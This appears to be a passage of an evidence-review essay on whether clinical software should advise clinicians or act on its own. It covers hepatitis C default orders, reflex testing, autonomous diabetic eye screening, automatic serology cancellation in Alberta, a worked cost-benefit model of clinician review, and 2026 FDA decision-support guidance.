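A default order, unlike a standing order, lets the clinician decline the test. Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, studied a default order for hepatitis C testing. Modern drugs cure this liver infection in more than 95% of treated patients, and Pennsylvania requires hospitals to offer the test to eligible inpatients. Two hospitals at the University of Pennsylvania had been using an interruptive alert that asked clinicians to order the test or give a reason for not ordering it. The researchers replaced the alert with a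 test already ticked in the list of orders that clinicians complete for each admission. Clinicians could untick it, but had to give a reason.

| Hepatitis C screening | Alert | Default order |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,405 | 3,229 |
| Test ordered | 42.4% | 80.5% |
| Test completed | 38.1% | 69.9% |
| Active infection found | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Mehta and colleagues randomised only the order in which two hospitals made the change, so differences between the hospitals could have affected the results. This is less of a worry because the effect was large. When the first hospital switched, its ordering rate rose by 42 percentage points, while the rate at the hospital still using the alert rose by six.

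The increase in infections found is less certain than the increase in tests, because the difference of 0.4 points could be due to chance (P = 0.06). It works out to roughly 80 extra tests for each extra infection found, which is a reasonable yield for a curable disease and a blood test that staff can add to the morning's samples.

Clinicians' choices also did little to improve the selection of patients. About 1.7% of completed tests found an active infection with the alert, compared with 1.5% with the default order. If clinicians had used the alert to select the highest-risk patients, the tests added by the default order should have found infections far less often. The numbers are small, though, and clinicians may have skipped the test because a patient refused it, which has little to do with risk.

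Infected patients then needed treatment. A special team followed up 49 of them during the study and connected 39 with a clinician. Of the 27 who went to clinicians in the same health system, 16 received a prescription for the drugs, and the system's pharmacy filled 12 of those.

### Reflex tests and eye examinations without a doctor

A reflex test is one that the laboratory runs automatically when an earlier result meets a set condition. Hepatitis C suits this approach because the first test detects antibodies, which can remain after the virus has gone, so a second test is needed to detect the virus itself. A laboratory with a reflex rule can run the second test without waiting for another order.

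*Hepatitis C Virus Reflex Testing Protocol in an Emergency Department* compares the five months before such a rule with the five months after it. Before the rule, 233 of 425 patients with antibodies had the second test (55%). Afterwards, 270 of 323 did (84%, or 87% of the tests ordered). The share of these tests that found the virus stayed at about 63%, so the additional tests were as useful as the earlier ones. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the increase, but the rule is the likely cause because it removed the step at which patients had been dropping out.

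The rule had much less effect on the next step, linking patients to follow-up care, which became the step where the most patients were lost. The department linked 45 patients before the change and 46 afterwards. As a share of patients with antibodies, that is a rise from 10.6% to 14.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

In some eye examinations, the software also replaces the specialist who reads the result. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and regular examinations catch the damage while doctors can still treat it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had their eyes photographed in the diabetes clinic, and software diagnosed them without a doctor's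 review. The other group received a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered.

All 81 people in the software group completed the examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group. Most of that gap probably comes from having the examination at once instead of making another appointment. Completion might have been just as high if a nurse had taken the same photographs for a specialist to read later. The trial protocol, not the software, determined who should be examined.

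The main advantage of removing the specialist is a faster result. The software flagged 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compared this with the 22% in the referral group, but those patients had not been told anything was wrong. A trial in Rwanda gives a fairer comparison, because software had flagged every patient in it. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of patients who got the software's result immediately went for further care, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a person to read the images. The difference was only just statistically significant.

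The faster process also produced false alarms. A specialist who reviewed the ACCESS images found that the software had caught every case but had a specificity of 78.9%. If the review covered all 81 people, 15 of the 25 flagged patients did not have the disease and faced an unnecessary appointment, which is tolerable. The investigators' affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which sells such software. US regulators had not cleared the system for patients this young.

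### Automatic cancellation in Alberta

The largest comparison concerns stopping tests rather than starting them. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* (Weyant, Zelyas and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.7 million orders over one year in Alberta, Canada. Serology tests check the blood for antibodies or for parts of a microbe. Many repeat tests are pointless because antibodies to an infection such as measles can last for life.

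The province used two checks with similar rules. When somebody placed an unnecessary order in the EHR, an alert showed why the order was unnecessary, often with the date of the earlier result. The clinician could still override the alert. When a sample reached the laboratory, software applied the rules again and cancelled the test without asking anyone. Alerts stopped 1.4% of the orders and automatic cancellation stopped 5.3%.

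Alerts could not appear for orders that arrived on paper or by telephone, and many community doctors still used paper. Automatic cancellation covered those orders too, so the results do not show that it was four times as effective at persuading or bypassing doctors. Weyant and colleagues could not say how many orders came on paper, so nobody can work out what share of the electronic orders the alerts stopped.

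The two methods also covered partly different tests. The standard panel for pregnant women had no alert, and its checks for immunity to rubella and chickenpox made up more than half of the automatic cancellations. Among tests that both methods covered, alerts stopped about 23,000 orders and automatic cancellation about 37,000, but for one hepatitis B antibody test, alerts stopped 5,692 orders and automatic cancellation 763.

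Clinicians accepted 99.4% of the alerts they saw, overriding 146 of 23,053. Replacing every alert with an automatic cancellation would have stopped at most 146 more tests. The advantage of automatic cancellation was that it reached more orders, so a province with no paper orders might hardly need it.

This 99.4% acceptance rate is far above the 25% for the Yale alert, probably because the Alberta rules relied on facts already in the record. Weyant and colleagues contrast their hepatitis B alert with an earlier one in a surgical department, which doctors followed 24% of the time. The earlier alert fired when the previous test had found no immunity, and a doctor may have a good reason to test such a patient again. But clinicians may also have accepted the Alberta alerts without reading them, as Weyant and colleagues acknowledge.

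Alerts had the clear advantage of appearing before anyone drew blood. Automatic cancellation saved four times as much on laboratory chemicals (about C$208,000 against C$52,000), but it happened after the patients' blood had been drawn.

The study has no data from before the checks began and did not measure whether cancelled tests harmed anyone. During the year, the province had to correct a rule that cancelled a test for recent hepatitis B infection if the patient had ever had a related positive result. It limited the rule to results more than six months old, probably because a doctor who has just seen a first positive result needs the cancelled test to tell a new infection from an old one. An alert would have let doctors override the rule for individual patients, but automatic cancellation applied the mistake to every patient the rule covered until somebody noticed it.

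### When is a person's review worth having?

A calculation with invented numbers shows when having a clinician review each recommendation is worthwhile. Suppose a computer makes 100 recommendations, and each useful test gains 10 units of health while each useless one loses 5. A reviewing clinician orders half of the useful tests and a fifth of the useless ones, and each review takes clinician time worth 0.5 units.

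If 60 of the recommendations are useful, automatic ordering gains 600 from those tests and loses 200 on the other 40, for a net gain of 400. With review, the clinician orders 30 useful tests, gaining 300, and eight useless ones, losing 40. Subtracting another 50 for the reviews leaves a net gain of 210.

| Useful tests per 100 recommendations | Automatic ordering | Advice with review |
|---|---|---|
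| 20 | −200 | −30 |
| 30 | −50 | 30 |
| 60 | 400 | 210 |
| 90 | 850 | 390 |

With these values, automatic ordering is better when more than about 39 of the 100 recommendations are useful, and review is better when between 25 and 39 are. Below 25, the hospital should switch the system off. That applies to the earlier rule for a test that 2% of patients need, because only 16% of its alerts were correct. With the more specific version, 65% of alerts were correct, which is enough for automatic ordering, so improving the rule mattered more than deciding who placed the order.

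The result depends heavily on how well the reviewer tells useful tests from useless ones. With 60 useful recommendations, a clinician who ordered 90% of the useful tests and only 10% of the useless ones would raise the total to 470, more than automatic ordering achieves. In the hepatitis C trial, clinicians seem to have picked patients little better than chance, and such a reviewer only reduces the number of tests.

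The harm of a useless test matters just as much. If each one did 20 units of harm instead of 5, as an unnecessary biopsy might, automatic ordering with 60 useful recommendations would produce a net loss of 200, while review would still produce a net gain of 90. This is a good reason to automate a second test on blood already in the laboratory but leave biopsies to a doctor and patient.

Default orders fall between advising and automatic ordering. Suppose clinicians remove 10% of the useful tests and 30% of the useless ones, and reviewing each order subtracts only 0.1 from the total. With 60 useful recommendations, the total is 390, nearly as good as automatic ordering. With 30, it is 15, compared with −50 for automatic ordering. A default order therefore suits advice that is usually right but has exceptions a clinician can spot quickly.

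The calculation leaves out what a hospital learns from its reviewers, whose overrides are a sign that a rule may be wrong. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes a similar point about autonomous eye software, which works faster and reaches more patients but loses the continual feedback that clinicians would provide.

### How far the medical evidence applies to AI agents

These comparisons are better evidence about carrying out advice than about agents in Gwern's sense. The Dexter and Alberta systems followed rules that people had written and approved in advance. They did not choose data in order to learn, or change their behaviour when a test turned out to be useless. A standing order is in effect a decision that doctors have already made and a computer applies many times.

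Hospitals also chose to automate actions that were cheap, safe and easy to specify, so automatic ordering looks better than it would for a scan or a biopsy. It would be harder to justify with language models, which tend to recommend more testing than physicians order, because it would order every test they recommended.

Poor reminders bias the comparison in the same direction. Clinicians ignore many of them with good reason, so the gap between advice and automatic action is larger than it would be with a very accurate adviser. Clinicians followed nearly all of the Alberta alerts, which supports this explanation. In the Kenyan trial, however, they seldom followed the language model's red alerts in full, although reviewers approved of most of those alerts. Better advice may close the gap in some settings, but not everywhere.

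Ordering a test for a patient also differs from choosing an image for training data, because the patient can bleed after a biopsy, worry about a false alarm or refuse the test. Even a fully automatic system needs patients to cooperate. In ACCESS, nine of the 25 people with an abnormal result did not see a specialist within six months.

Most of these systems automated a single action, and reflex testing added just one more. Gwern's argument is strongest for long chains of actions, where waiting for approval at every step would matter most. Microsoft's benchmark let models choose whole sequences of tests, but it used written cases and had no comparison group in which a clinician approved each step. A useful trial would randomise patients whose problem needs several inexpensive, low-risk tests. The computer would order the tests on its own for one group and need a clinician's approval for each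 test in the other. The trial would count both missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

### What US device rules require in 2026

In the United States, the difference between advising and acting helps to determine whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions. The FDA explained how it interprets them in guidance issued on January 29, 2026:

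- The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation.

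Much of the software that recommends tests can meet these conditions. The FDA's examples include reminders about overdue blood sugar tests in diabetes, alerts about redundant test orders, and software that uses a patient's symptoms to produce a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. Software that placed orders without a clinician would have trouble meeting the third condition, because it would replace the clinician's judgement.

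Software that only gives advice can still be regulated as a device, however. The software in the EAGLE trial only suggested an ultrasound, but it would fail the first condition because it analysed electrocardiograms. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. A device can still be autonomous. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, the FDA authorised the first diagnostic AI that works without a clinician's interpretation after a trial with 900 patients. That system, for diabetic eye disease, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

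The FDA loosened its rules on single recommendations this year. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it added conditions that the law did not contain. The FDA revised the guidance on January 6 and replaced that version three weeks later. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements on software that recommends a single option, such as one specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

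Urgent decisions are still an exception. The FDA does not think clinicians can properly review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is time-critical, and it warns that automation bias gets worse when time is short. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or similar event may escape enforcement, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours does not.

The fourth condition depends on what the software allows clinicians to review, even though they may leave a clear explanation unread, as they do many alerts. The FDA recommends meeting it with plain-language information about the method, the data behind it, the results of validation studies and any missing facts about the patient. A sentence or two can be enough for a potassium rule, but the condition would be much harder to meet for a general language model, because its advice comes from a huge body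 of text and not from a rule that anyone can look up.
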